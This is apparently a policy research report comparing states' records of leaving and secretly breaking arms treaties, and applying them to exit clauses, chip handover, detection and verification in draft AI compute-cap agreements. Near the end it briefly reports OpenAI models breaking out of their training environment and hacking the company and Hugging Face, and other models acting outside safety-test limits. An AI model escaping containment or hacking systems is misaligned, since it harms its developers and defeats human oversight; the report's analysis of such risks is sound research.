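The US exit from the ABM Treaty in 2002 would alone have been a poor guide to what the country did over the next decade. The United States signed two more arms treaties with Russia and did not leave another arms treaty until 2019. But starting in 2018, it left the Iran deal, the INF Treaty and Open Skies within about two and a half years.

U.S. exits have varied with the president. Since 2001 the United States has made eight of the exit decisions discussed so far, counting the order covering 66 bodies as one decision and including Bush's 2005 exit from the consular protocol. Trump made six of them, in less than six years in office. Bush made the other two, and Obama and Biden made none.

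All eight decisions came under Republicans, but six were Trump's, and those six are not independent because they came from one man with settled views. If we count presidents instead, two of four left agreements and both were Republicans, which would occur by chance one time in six. Counting each decision separately makes the pattern look much stronger. Republicans have governed for about 14 of the nearly 26 years since Bush took office, so if the eight decisions had fallen at random over that time, the chance that all of them would come under Republicans would be less than 1%.

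So the record is strong evidence about Trump and weaker evidence about his party. Democratic presidents have also left treaties. Jimmy Carter gave a year's notice in 1978 to end the defence treaty with Taiwan, and Biden ended a tax treaty with Hungary in 2022. Some of the treaties Trump left had been signed by Republican presidents, including the INF Treaty, Open Skies and the climate convention.

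John Bolton's influence may also help explain why the United States left both the ABM and INF treaties, but Trump left Open Skies after dismissing Bolton and has left more agreements in his second term without him.

This clustering only partly reassures a treaty partner. Since 2001 no party has held the presidency for more than eight years in a row, so any ten-year agreement would have spanned presidents from both parties. The next president may also leave a withdrawal in place, as Biden did with Open Skies.

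In *Withdrawal from arms control treaties*, a chapter for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Ahlström compared the American and North Korean withdrawals. Ahlström found the reasons unpersuasive in both cases, saw no negative consequences for either country, and thought early on that this might make other states more willing to leave. Withdrawals from arms treaties have become more frequent, but mostly since 2019. If the early exits had set the example, other governments would probably have followed it sooner. Worsening relations between the major powers explain the timing better.

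### Do cheats cheat again, and do they also leave?

Moscow has admitted two covert breaches, the biological weapons programme and the Krasnoyarsk radar. The 9M729 missile is very probably a third. American officials also accuse Russia of keeping an undeclared chemical weapons programme and using such weapons in two assassination attempts. International inspectors confirmed that a nerve agent was used in both attempts but did not say who used it. These cases involve four agreements and several kinds of weapon, so they are hard to dismiss as one rogue project.

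Longer lists of alleged violations deserve more caution. The Washington Times (2020) reported that a 2020 American report cited Russian violations or failures under nine agreements. That list mixed binding treaties with political commitments, and the administration had an interest in making it long because it was leaving treaties. The same administration's finding that Russia was complying with New START is more persuasive because it went against that interest.

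A change of leader seems to matter less to the Russian pattern than to the American one. The biological weapons programme lasted through several Soviet leaders, including Gorbachev, who admitted to the radar violation. If the American finding about today's programme is correct, it also survived the Soviet collapse. Secret programmes have laboratories, budgets and staff that can outlast the leader who approved them, and a new leader may not learn everything about the programmes he inherits. The United States withdraws from treaties in public, and a new president can sometimes reverse the decision with a signature.

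Russia cheated but also formally left the conventional forces treaty and Open Skies, and North Korea announced its exit after years of violations. In the invented example of keepers, leavers and cheaters, a cheater had only a 10% chance of leaving a treaty openly within ten years, but these cases suggest a higher figure. If the chance were 30%, the probability that a state is a cheater would be about 35% after an open exit, instead of 15%. That is almost the same as before the exit, so leaving openly would offer no reassurance about deception.

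There is less sign that leaving predicts cheating. Nobody has established that the United States followed an exit with a covert breach of another arms treaty. It finished destroying its declared chemical weapons under international verification in July 2023, eleven years past the deadline, but it had been open about the delay. The U.S. Department of State also says that the United States complied with all its arms control obligations in 2024, but this is a self-assessment. The five European states left too recently for their later conduct to provide evidence.

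### What so few cases can show

Several rows of the table record connected events. Russia suspended New START, left the conventional forces treaty and revoked its test-ban ratification in the same year, during one war. Its exit from Open Skies was a response to the American exit. Counting these as four independent signs of Russian unreliability would overstate the evidence, as would counting the 66 American withdrawals in January 2026 as 66 separate signs of American unreliability.

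The table also leaves out the treaties that both countries kept. In Schmidt's data, states withdrew from multilateral treaties less than 2% as often as they joined them, and nobody has a comparable figure for covert breaches. Without such comparisons, we cannot tell how much more likely a state that has left or cheated is to do the same again. We also cannot separate a state's character from its circumstances, because the United States and Russia are unusually powerful and other states have fewer ways to punish them.

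A few cases are enough to disprove simple rules. North Korea announced its exit from a treaty it had already violated, so an open exit doesn't prove that a state was honest until then. Russia complied with New START despite violating other treaties, so a state that cheats on one treaty won't necessarily break every treaty it signs. Finland had a good record of staying in treaties and complying with them, and its exit from the mine ban shows that even such a state may leave when a neighbour becomes dangerous enough.

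## What do drafts of an AI agreement say about leaving?

No treaty yet limits how powerful an AI system a state may build, but researchers have drafted some, and they had to decide how a member could leave. An early draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (Miotti, 2023), copies the supreme-interests clause of the nuclear treaties almost word for word. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is much stricter. MIRI's researchers fear that superintelligence, AI much smarter than people at every mental task, could lead to human extinction. Finke (2026) surveyed the exit terms of older treaties and recommended terms for an AI agreement. Governments have also negotiated one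 binding AI treaty that is open for signature, the Council of Europe's *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

All three proposals would cap the computing power used to train a system, measured in arithmetic operations. Miotti and the MIRI draft both set the ban at 10^24 operations. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about four times that many. The Council of Europe's convention has no such cap.

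| | Reasons for leaving | Notice | Duties before leaving | Position afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABM and INF Treaties | Extraordinary events, which the state judges and describes | 6 months | None | Free of the limits |
| Miotti | The same | 6 months | None | Free of the limits |
| Scher and colleagues | Extraordinary events, with no duty to describe them | 12 months | Hand over or disable large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment | Members may still use force against dangerous AI work |
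| Finke | Extraordinary events | 4 months | None proposed | Free of the limits |
| Council of Europe | None needed | 3 to 4 months | None | Free of the convention |

### Easy exits

Under Miotti's draft, a state withdraws by notifying the UN Secretary-General, and the withdrawal takes effect six months later. Governments have accepted this wording for decades, which should make it easier to negotiate. Another reason for a usable exit, according to Finke, is that a government's view of AI's risks and benefits will probably change faster than its views on most other subjects. A state that cannot leave when its view changes is more likely to cheat, especially if nobody can physically stop it.

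Miotti's clause is weak because the leaving state keeps all its chips. Members have to report where their large concentrations of advanced hardware are, but the ban covers only AI systems, not hardware. A state could therefore expand its data centres during the six-month notice period and start a forbidden training run the day after it ends. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, rates Nvidia's H100 chip at 990 trillion operations per second. At half that speed, 10,000 of these chips would pass the cap in a little over two days. The notice period helps partners that can prepare in that time, but nothing slows the leaving state down afterwards.

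The Council of Europe's convention is even easier to leave. Article 35 lets a member denounce it at any time without giving reasons. Withdrawal takes effect on the first day of the month after three months have passed since the notice arrived, so a notice that arrives on 10 January ends a state's membership on 1 May.

Such short notice does little harm because the convention aims to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when people use AI. It excludes national defence, lets members exempt national security work, and mostly leaves out research on systems not yet in use, so a state that left would gain no military head start for others to match.

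The convention is not yet in force. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. The European Union ratified it in May 2026, and Bosnia and Herzegovina followed on 28 October, according to the Council of Europe's *Recent Changes for Treaties* (2026). Only Bosnia is a member state, so at least two of the remaining three ratifications must come from member states. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists 21 signatories, including the United States, Britain, Japan and the European Union, but not China or Russia.

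A signatory that loses interest does not need Article 35, because it can choose not to ratify. The slow start has several possible causes, but it suggests that an easy exit is not enough to make governments join quickly.

### Why four months, and why twelve?

Finke imagines an agreement between China and the members of NATO, with some states outside it that could still develop advanced AI. One of these outsiders, previously far behind, obtains enough chips for a training run at the agreed limit and starts building a data centre for them. Finke wants members to have time to stay ahead of it. Finke cites the research group Epoch AI, which found that the fastest frontier data centre to be completed took about four months to build, and that the fastest planned build of a one-gigawatt data centre would take twelve. If the notice period were four months, a member that announced its exit when construction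 began would be free of the limit by the time the outsider's data centre opened.

In Finke's argument, a member can safely remain bound for at most four months. The MIRI draft sets twelve months because inspectors need time to make sure that the leaving state can no longer build dangerous AI. Finke is mainly worried that an outsider will overtake the members, while Scher and colleagues are mainly worried that a member will leave to race ahead of everyone else. A negotiator who shares both worries cannot address them with a single period.

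Finke's figure also works only if members notice the construction at once. A member that noticed after two months would still be bound for two months after the data centre opened. Finke accepts that construction may get faster and that members might be able to track or prevent such projects, either of which would change the figure.

Four months' notice could be too short for the remaining members. They would probably not finish in time if they had to build large data centres. If they already had suitable ones, they could give their own notice the next day and be free of the agreement one day after the first state. Their disadvantage would then come mostly from what the first state had prepared before announcing its withdrawal. Permitted preparation of this kind let the United States test a missile 16 days after the INF Treaty ended.

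There are precedents for both lengths of notice. Finke places four months at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements that Koremenos and Nau analysed, so most required longer notice. Scher and colleagues point to the Outer Space Treaty, which requires a year, although the Chemical Weapons Convention requires only 90 days. The 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons also requires twelve months, and keeps a state at war bound until the war ends. No nuclear-armed state has joined that treaty and no member has left it, so it provides no evidence that a government would wait a year to escape limits on a weapon it badly wanted.

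### An agreement with no way out

Finke would omit the withdrawal clause if no outside state could realistically compete. Members would still be bound for only a limited time, because Finke proposes that the agreement end after five years unless the parties settle the conditions for relaxing it or extend it by two more years.

Finke supports this with the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty and the disputes over withdrawals from the ABM Treaty and the NPT. But after a first term of about 14 years, any member could end the naval treaty on two years' notice without giving reasons, as Japan did. Its history therefore supports a fixed first term more strongly than it supports having no exit at all.

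Leaving out the withdrawal clause might not keep members in. Finke thinks an outsider with a realistic chance of overtaking the members would be one of the likelier grounds for leaving under Article 62 of the Vienna Convention, the rule on changed circumstances. If negotiators had omitted the clause because they believed no outsider could compete, a future government could argue that the basis of its consent had changed unexpectedly. Other members would probably dispute this, and would have no agreed notice period to rely on.

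Finke acknowledges that a fixed term has its own drawback, because developers who expected the agreement to lapse could spend its last months preparing to expand. This would surprise nobody, since everyone would know the end date years in advance, but a state could still gain a head start without using an exit clause or breaking a rule.

### Giving up the chips

Scher and colleagues wanted barriers to leaving because one state's exit could lead others to follow it into a race. Their agreement has no end date, but they note that the INF Treaty was also meant to last indefinitely and still ended.

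In the draft by Scher and colleagues, any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, may operate only in a monitored facility. Inspectors should therefore know where most of a country's computing power is before it gives notice. In the twelve months after notice, the leaving state must help inspectors certify that it will be unable to train or run dangerous AI. It must either permanently disable its large clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment or move them abroad, into the control of someone the agreement's Executive Council approves. Scher and colleagues say these duties go beyond anything they could readily find in earlier withdrawal clauses.

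Giving up its chips would remove most of what a state could gain by leaving. The largest cluster it could keep outside monitored facilities, 16 H100s, would need two years at full speed to reach 10^24 operations. As long as the state really gave up its chips, the other members would not have to guess why it was leaving or whether it was honest.

Dismantling its AI hardware would also be a lot to ask of a government that believes its supreme interests are in danger. The agreement allows members to keep using existing AI, so companies, hospitals and public services would depend on the same chips. If the United States or China left, it would lose a major industry as well as its computing power. Under the treaty on the book's website, only members may own or operate hardware that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised, so a state that leaves is treated like one that never joined, except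 that it has a year to dismantle what it built.

A government determined to build superintelligence would have the strongest reason to refuse to hand over its chips. It could give notice, keep them and wait. This would be an open breach rather than a lawful exit, since the government would still be bound during the twelve-month notice period, but it would at least warn the others. A more cautious government might hide some chips before giving notice, because the handover can only cover hardware that inspectors know about. Helfer's safety-valve argument implies that stricter exit terms make secret cheating more attractive compared with leaving.

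The draft is weakest when the United States or China is the state leaving. They are the first members of the Executive Council, which can order a challenge inspection (an inspection of a suspected secret site) only by consensus. The exit article does not suspend a leaving member's seat, so either country could apparently block an inspection of its own territory during the year when the others most needed one. The version on the book's website has a 15-member council that approves inspections by majority vote. That would solve the problem, but great powers might be less willing to join if others could outvote them.

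### Force against a state that has left

Even after a state gave up its chips and left, the MIRI draft would let members take "Protective Actions" against it if there were credible evidence that it was working towards superintelligence. These actions include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes on AI hardware. Members should try sanctions and other measures first unless there is an emergency. They must keep the action proportionate, explain it publicly and stop when the threat ends.

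Members promise not to regard such an action as aggression, but a treaty does not normally bind a state that has left it, so an attack on a former member would need another legal basis. The draft cites the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that article refers to an armed attack, and many lawyers would deny that training an AI system is one.

Scher and colleagues cite the sanctions that the UN Security Council imposed on North Korea in 2006, after it left the NPT and tested a nuclear weapon. That precedent shows that leaving a treaty does not protect a state from punishment. But the sanctions rested on the Security Council's own authority, and the United States and China can each veto its decisions. Scher and colleagues also concede that the consequences did not stop North Korea's nuclear programme.

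The threat to bomb data centres is most believable against states that could not retaliate. Bombing them in a country with nuclear weapons could start a nuclear war, so the two members whose exit would matter most would have the least to fear from this article.

### Shut-off switches and licences that lapse

A handover needs the leaving government's cooperation, so Scher and colleagues mention physical barriers that negotiators could add. Their draft does not require them.

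American and Chinese officials could install shut-off switches in each other's large clusters, so that either country could permanently disable the other's. Alternatively, manufacturers could build every new AI chip with a lock that requires several governments to keep renewing its licence. If a state left, the others would stop renewing its licences and its chips would stop working. Members could also put important data centres in third countries, where others could seize or destroy them after a member left.

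A licence has one clear advantage over a shut-off switch, which is that the chips stop by default. A shut-off command has to reach the chips, and a state that planned to leave could disconnect the cluster or remove the switch beforehand. But the licences would apply only to new chips, and older ones would keep working, so the system would offer little protection in its first years.

Both devices also give the leaving state power over the members that stay. It could destroy their clusters as it leaves, or refuse to renew their licences. The prospect of mutual loss might discourage members from leaving. In a crisis, however, a government that expected the other side to use its switch would have a reason to use its own first. A licensing system could avoid some of this danger by cancelling a state's vote when it gives notice of withdrawal, but switches that cause permanent damage are harder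 to make safe.

Third countries would have to resist pressure from the great power that owned the chips. Governments would also be reluctant to run military or intelligence work there, so this method suits commercial data centres better.

Scher and colleagues think that "a little technological investment" could make such methods available. That seems optimistic, because in the same document they list tamper-resistant chip controls among the things governments still need to develop, and they expect inspectors to need continuing physical access to chips at first. A state trying to defeat a lock would also have the chip, its own engineers and plenty of time.

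Finke also describes proposals for members to hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure. Finke hopes these locks will work but cautiously assumes they will not exist, and writes that a great power's main reason to comply would then be the damage a violation would do to its reputation. A partner's record would matter much more without reliable locks, because members would have to judge from past conduct whether a state would honour the exit terms it had signed.

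### What cheap exits say about costly ones

The American exits from the ABM and INF Treaties are poor evidence on that point, because the conditions for leaving were easy to meet. The United States had to state its reasons and give six months' notice, but it did not have to surrender any weapons, radars or factories. Even the full year's notice under the Paris Agreement was almost no burden, because the US emissions target was not legally binding.

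Observing an easy notice period before leaving an AI agreement reveals little about whether a state would also surrender its chips. As a hypothetical example, suppose a partner thinks a state is equally likely to surrender its chips or refuse, and that states that would surrender them observe a six-month notice period 95% of the time, while states that would refuse observe it 90% of the time. Seeing the state observe the notice period then raises the probability that it would surrender its chips from 50% to only 51%.

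Cases in which exit terms seriously constrained a state would be more informative, but they are few and not encouraging. Ukraine suspended the mine ban convention when it could not leave, and North Korea gave only one day's final notice under the NPT. But both governments were in unusual positions, and neither is a good guide to how the United States or China would behave.

States have sometimes destroyed valuable weapons under inspection. The United States and the Soviet Union did so under the INF Treaty, and the United States later eliminated its declared chemical weapons. These cases are better evidence that a state will give up something valuable, but each country was staying in a treaty that restricted others too. A state leaving under the MIRI draft would have to disarm while its rivals kept their monitored chips. If Scher and colleagues are right that earlier withdrawal clauses contain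 no duty to disarm on leaving, no state has a record of honouring one.

The United States accused Russia of a material breach of the INF Treaty and used that as legal grounds to suspend its own compliance at once. A state leaving an AI agreement could make the same kind of accusation against another member and claim the right to suspend its duty to hand over chips. The accusation against Russia was very likely true, but training runs are easier to hide than missile flights, so a false accusation about AI might be harder to disprove. The Vienna Convention allows a treaty to set its own rules for breaches, so negotiators could require the handover to continue even while the leaving state alleges that another member has cheated.

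Members would also get some evidence before anyone tried to leave. The MIRI draft requires every state to declare its large clusters and move them into monitored facilities when the agreement begins, which is expensive and exposes sensitive sites. If a state did this promptly and no undeclared clusters turned up later, its partners would have more evidence about its willingness to give up chips than either American exit provides.

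## Which record matters more for a partner in an AI agreement?

No state has a record of handing over its AI chips when it leaves a treaty, so a government considering an AI agreement must judge its partner by other conduct. To compare a history of leaving with a history of cheating, it needs a common measure, such as the head start, meaning the months of progress a state gains before the others can match it. The head start depends on the terms of the agreement as well as on the partner, so a record that is alarming under one agreement may matter little under another.

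### Counting the months

When a state leaves openly, the other parties can start preparing on the day it gives notice. The state's head start is their response time minus the notice period, or zero if the notice period is longer. When a state cheats, the other parties don't start preparing until they find out, so its head start is the detection lag plus their response time.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the other parties always need six months to respond. A state that has left treaties before has a 10% chance each year of leaving this one and a 1% chance of secretly breaking it. A state that has cheated before has a 2% chance of leaving and an 8% chance of secretly breaking it. The expected head start per year is the chance of leaving times the head start from leaving, plus the chance of cheating times the head start from cheating.

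If the agreement requires twelve months' notice and a breach stays hidden for 18 months, a state gains no head start by withdrawing but gains 24 months by cheating. The expected head start per year is 0.24 months for a state that has lawfully withdrawn from a treaty before and 1.92 months, eight times as much, for one that has covertly violated a treaty.

If the agreement requires four months' notice and a breach takes one month to detect, a state gains a two-month head start by withdrawing and a seven-month head start by breaching. The expected head start is then 0.27 months a year for a state that has withdrawn from a past treaty and 0.60 for one that has cheated.

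Good verification may also discourage cheating. If it cuts the past cheat's breach rate from 8% to 2% a year, that state's expected head start falls to 0.18 months, and the past leaver becomes the more worrying partner. The leaver's breach rate would presumably fall too, but it was already so low that the leaver would remain the more worrying of the two.

| Agreement | Past leaver (months a year) | Past cheat (months a year) |
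|---|---|---|
| 12 months' notice, 18-month detection lag | 0.24 | 1.92 |
| 4 months' notice, 1-month detection lag | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| The same, with the cheat's breaches cut to 2% | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| The same, but the cheat leaves when it cannot cheat | 0.27 | 0.30 |

Faster detection alone would not have reversed the order. Even if the others discovered every breach immediately, they would still need six months to respond, and the past cheat's expected head start would be 0.52 months a year, compared with 0.26 for the leaver. With four months' notice and a one-month lag, the order reverses only if the cheat's breaches fall below about 3.3% a year. Verification therefore has to deter cheating as well as expose it.

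The gap between the two partners also shrinks as verification improves, from 1.68 months a year in the first row to 0.09 in the third, so a partner's record matters most when nobody can check what it is doing.

### What the averages hide

A small chance of a long head start can have the same average as a large chance of a short one. In the third row, most of the leaver's average of 0.27 months comes from a 10% chance of getting two months ahead, while most of the cheat's 0.18 comes from a 2% chance of getting seven months ahead. If two months makes little difference but seven could be decisive, the past cheat is the more dangerous partner despite its lower average, because it is twice as likely as the leaver to get seven months ahead.

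The calculation also leaves out the restraint that everyone loses when an agreement ends. At the original rates, the chance of the state still being in the agreement after ten years is about 35% for the past leaver and 82% for the past cheat. But a discovered breach can also end an agreement. If it always did, the agreement's chance of lasting ten years would be 31% with the past leaver and 35% with the past cheat. The ABM Treaty survived the discovery of the Krasnoyarsk radar, but the INF Treaty did not survive the 9M729 missile. A partner that mainly wants the agreement to last should therefore ask whether it could get a breach corrected without leaving.

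A state may also prepare lawfully before it gives notice, as the United States did before its missile test in August 2019. If such preparation adds three months to a leaving state's head start, a state that leaves under four months' notice gets a head start of five months instead of two. With the third row's other assumptions unchanged, the past leaver's expected head start rises to 0.57 months a year and the past cheat's to 0.24. The other members could make the same preparations, but then every member would be getting ready to race while the agreement was still in force.

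Finally, a state that can no longer cheat may decide to leave. Suppose verification cuts the past cheat's breaches from 8% to 2% a year but raises its exits from 2% to 8%. Its expected head start is then 0.30 months, slightly more than the leaver's but half of what it was before verification discouraged the cheating. Turning hidden breaches into open exits would therefore help the other parties even if the state became no more loyal to the agreement.

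### How long could a secret AI project stay hidden?

Nobody has measured how long it takes to detect a violation of an AI agreement, because no agreement yet limits AI training. Researchers have studied how large a data centre has to be before others can find it, but this is only an indirect guide to how long the search would take.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, conclude that others could find most data centres with computing power equal to 10,000 or more H100 chips if nobody was trying to hide them. A site of that size draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on such a small building. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container with nothing unusual outside. They cite a test in which software searching satellite images found every data centre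 above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones in the sample.

Concealment makes the search much harder. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although hiding the larger ones would be difficult. Of 20.2 million AI chips produced worldwide, researchers have traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Many of the rest could probably be traced too, which would leave on the order of a million unaccounted for.

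These sizes roughly indicate how quickly inspectors would have to act. If H100s run at half their rated speed, 1,000 of them would reach the MIRI draft's cap of 10^24 operations in about 23 days, and 100 would take nearly eight months. Inspectors who found a hidden site after a month could therefore be too late to stop its first forbidden training run. But the violator would gain little from that run, since some existing models were trained with more computing power. Other proposals set the ban at 10^27 operations, which would take 100,000 chips nearly eight months. A higher cap gives inspectors more time to find a violation but allows everyone to build more powerful systems.

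The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is more optimistic about finding chips. Its Plan A is a proposed agreement under which the United States and China would pause development of the most capable AI systems from 2035 to 2040. *Introducing Plan A* estimates that the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips, because most are in enormous data centres and customer records would lead to the rest. Even so, the missing 1.5% of the 20.2 million chips already produced would be about 300,000 chips. The group is also unsure how well a secret project would do, and *Additional Research for Plan A* reports "substantial uncertainty" and differing intuitions within the team.

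Other detection methods do not depend on a building's size. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests tracking spending on chips and other equipment, as well as the hundreds to thousands of experts who could contribute to frontier AI or chip production. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that inspections are becoming less useful as developers get better at spreading training over many small clusters, but that whistleblowers and records of who has held each chip could still expose a violation.

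A one-month lag is plausible for a declared data centre with inspectors and cameras inside. The other parties might also discover a large new site before it opened, since even the fastest take months to build and satellites can see the construction. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends satellite images as one method among several. But a cluster built from chips that a state hid before the agreement began could stay secret for years. The United States took about three years to recognize the 9M729 violation, so an 18-month lag is not especially pessimistic for a hidden cluster.

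### Progress that needs few chips

Better software lets developers train an equally capable system with less computing power, so a state could make forbidden progress without a large data centre. Researchers developed about half of the software innovations behind the leading models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide, according to a study that Scher (2026) discusses in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*. Scher calls clusters that small "effectively undetectable".

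Many ideas that work well on a few chips fail at a larger scale, and some of the most important innovations show their full value only in large training runs. A secret research group would therefore eventually want more chips, which would make it easier to find, but it could postpone the large tests until its government was ready to leave the agreement. The MIRI draft would require a leaving state to hand over its chips, but the state would inevitably keep what its researchers had learned.

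Software progress would also make later violations harder to detect. Suppose the computing power needed for a given system halves every year. A system that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 12,500 in three years, close to the size at which satellites begin to miss data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that governments would have to keep lowering the cap to cover the same dangers, and that finding hidden capacity is the part of enforcement most likely to fail as the cap falls. Violations could therefore take much longer to detect later in an agreement than at its start, and a partner's history of cheating would matter more each year.

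The MIRI draft would ban some AI research for this reason. Scher guesses that a ban would reduce work on frontier AI to 1–10% of its earlier level, because most people and companies obey the law, but calls this figure speculative. The estimate is also of little use for judging a secret project run by a government that has decided to break the ban.

Scher puts the most weight on whistleblowers for finding such a project. An American programme that pays people who report financial crimes has awarded more than $2 billion since 2010, and governments could offer AI researchers similar rewards, or asylum for their families. Inspectors could also interview researchers and demand to visit suspicious sites at short notice. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its members demand such visits anywhere in another member state, but none has ever done so.

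These methods work best while research depends on people who might talk. AI systems already do a growing share of AI research, and Scher expects them to do much more of it by the time any agreement takes effect. AI systems are easy to copy and harder to detect than human researchers. A project run by a few trusted officials and many copies of an AI system would have far fewer potential whistleblowers.

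### Would the risk of being caught be enough?

The third row of the table depends on verification deterring a state that would otherwise cheat. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models when this would happen. In the model, two countries pause their AI development when one is six months behind the other. If the follower secretly resumes, it needs twelve months to catch up with the paused leader. This is longer than its original lag because about four-fifths of its progress at first comes from learning what the leader already knows, and there is less left to learn as the gap closes.

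The follower catches up sooner if it starts cheating later in the pause. Gan assumes that both countries keep adding chips and double their computing power every six months, so a secret project that starts later has more computing power to use. The catch-up time falls to 8.6 months if the project starts a year into the pause, and to 5.7 months if it starts two years in. If the leader needed one month to detect the project and six to respond, it would still be in time at one year but too late at two. If detection took 18 months, the leader would be too late even if the project started when the pause did. A leader that only has to restart its own paused programme might respond in much less than six months, and Gan considers delays of no more than two months.

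Gan then asks how likely detection has to be to remove the incentive to cheat. In the main example, a government values mutual restraint at 2.5, a secret advance that nobody answers at 3.2, and an open race at 1. If the others detect cheating in time, an open race follows. With a 32% chance of being caught in time, cheating has an expected value of 2.5, the same as complying. This supports the idea that imperfect verification can prevent many breaches. But at that level of monitoring, 68% of the governments that cheated anyway would not be caught in time.

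Gan acknowledges that the payoffs are not based on evidence. A government that valued winning more highly would be deterred only by a greater chance of being caught, and a past cheat may be such a government. The others must also be willing to act once they catch a cheat, and Reagan's advisers had no military response to offer over Krasnoyarsk. Gan finds a similar problem in AI. When the model assumes a very high risk of catastrophe from a race, the leader at first prefers to keep waiting even after it catches the follower cheating, so the prospect of being caught does not deter the follower. The threat to resume development becomes believable only after about six months of safety research has made a race less dangerous.

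Closely matched rivals have even less time to respond. If the follower is still six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader, it can catch up in 4.4 months. Scher and colleagues thought in 2025 that the nearest Chinese company would catch up only about six months into an American pause. An agreement between such close rivals would need much faster detection than the ABM or INF Treaty did.

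### Where the talks stand

The United States and China are discussing AI but have not agreed to limit it. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, they agreed to start a new round of talks on AI safety. Former American officials interviewed for *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) argued that such talks would be useful even without an agreement, because Washington would learn about China's advances and weaknesses.

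Both governments had more to discuss that summer. In July a group of OpenAI models broke out of their training environment and hacked the company and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Models from other developers, including the Chinese company Moonshot, also acted outside the limits of their safety tests, according to the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety*.

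In September the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York. The Americans proposed a way for each government to notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges as "candid, in-depth and constructive". Roytburg (2026) pointed out in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails at the time.

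Xi Jinping visited the White House later that month. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the two governments agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with a meeting by November. They also agreed to open a channel for reporting incidents. In its account of the visit, China added that AI must remain under human control.

The Star's *US and China race to shape AI agenda ahead of Xi-Trump talks* (2026) reported that officials were discussing in October whether to make AI cooperation an outcome of Trump's next meeting with Xi, due in Shenzhen in November.

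Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, argues that the September agreement was a confidence-building measure rather than arms control, because it restrained neither country and included no verification or enforcement. Cold War measures of this kind were voluntary steps that made rivals less secretive and lowered the risk of accidental escalation. A routine channel for raising suspicions could still be useful under a later agreement. It might, for example, have shortened the American delay in confronting Russia over the 9M729 missile.

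These talks set no limits that either country could withdraw from or violate, so they add little to either record. Even perfect attendance would be almost no evidence of whether a government would stop a training run it badly wanted.

### Trust or checks?

Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that the two countries can make an agreement without trusting each other. Wagman, who used to lead Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, does not expect perfect verification, but thinks an agreement could work if cheating were easy enough to detect, and damaging enough to the cheater, that each government preferred to comply. Scher and colleagues also designed the MIRI draft for parties that do not trust each other, and it would give the United States and China the means to check each other independently.

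Others think that checks require some trust first. In its 2022 review of nuclear policy, the American government said that progress in arms control needs reliable partners and a foundation of trust (cited in Fujimoto and Benz, 2026, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*). One reason is that inspections reveal secrets. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, political scientists whom Gan cites, argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can threaten a state's security. An inspector who can tell whether a data centre is training a forbidden model may also learn how the model works or where to attack the building.

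AI may make this problem worse. Inspectors under the INF Treaty measured the neutrons given off by warheads to distinguish a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same from outside. Fujimoto and Benz point out that experts have no comparable measurement for whether an AI system will be harmful. Inspectors can count chips and measure electricity, but those figures do not show what a model can do.

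Wagman's own proposal has the same difficulty. Wagman wants governments to agree in advance on warning signs, such as AI systems doing more AI research by themselves or trying to manipulate their evaluations, and to slow development when these appear. Outsiders might be able to see unusual growth in computing power, another suggested sign. Detecting the others would mostly require access to a company's internal work, the access a distrustful government is least willing to give.

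Wagman is more convincing about cheating. American and Soviet leaders did not trust each other in 1987, but they agreed to destroy missiles under inspection, and Russia later kept within New START's limits while it was violating the INF Treaty. Verification can replace much of the trust a partner would otherwise need in a state's honesty, but it cannot stop the state from using a withdrawal clause, so the partner must still judge whether the state will stay. Strict exit terms like those in the MIRI draft could limit the damage if it left.

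### A partner with little record

China has accepted few limits on its forces, so it has had few chances to comply with such limits, violate them or withdraw from them. It never joined the INF Treaty, and New START did not cover it, so its clean record under those treaties is not evidence of reliability. Its political promises on AI have been fairly easy to keep. In 2024 it agreed with the United States that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, and in a 2021 paper on military AI it warned that the technology could cause strategic miscalculation. Lonergan treats these as signs of shared concern, but neither required China to give up a weapon or a data centre.

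China has made at least one irregular exit, from the International Rice Commission, but it would be foolish to predict its conduct under an AI agreement from that.

The American case shows that a powerful state may leave a treaty when its military plans change, and the Russian case shows that a state may secretly break a treaty it could have left. China would face similar temptations under an AI agreement, including the wish to keep a rival restrained while it catches up. But its government may respond differently from Washington or Moscow, so neither case is direct evidence of China's intentions.

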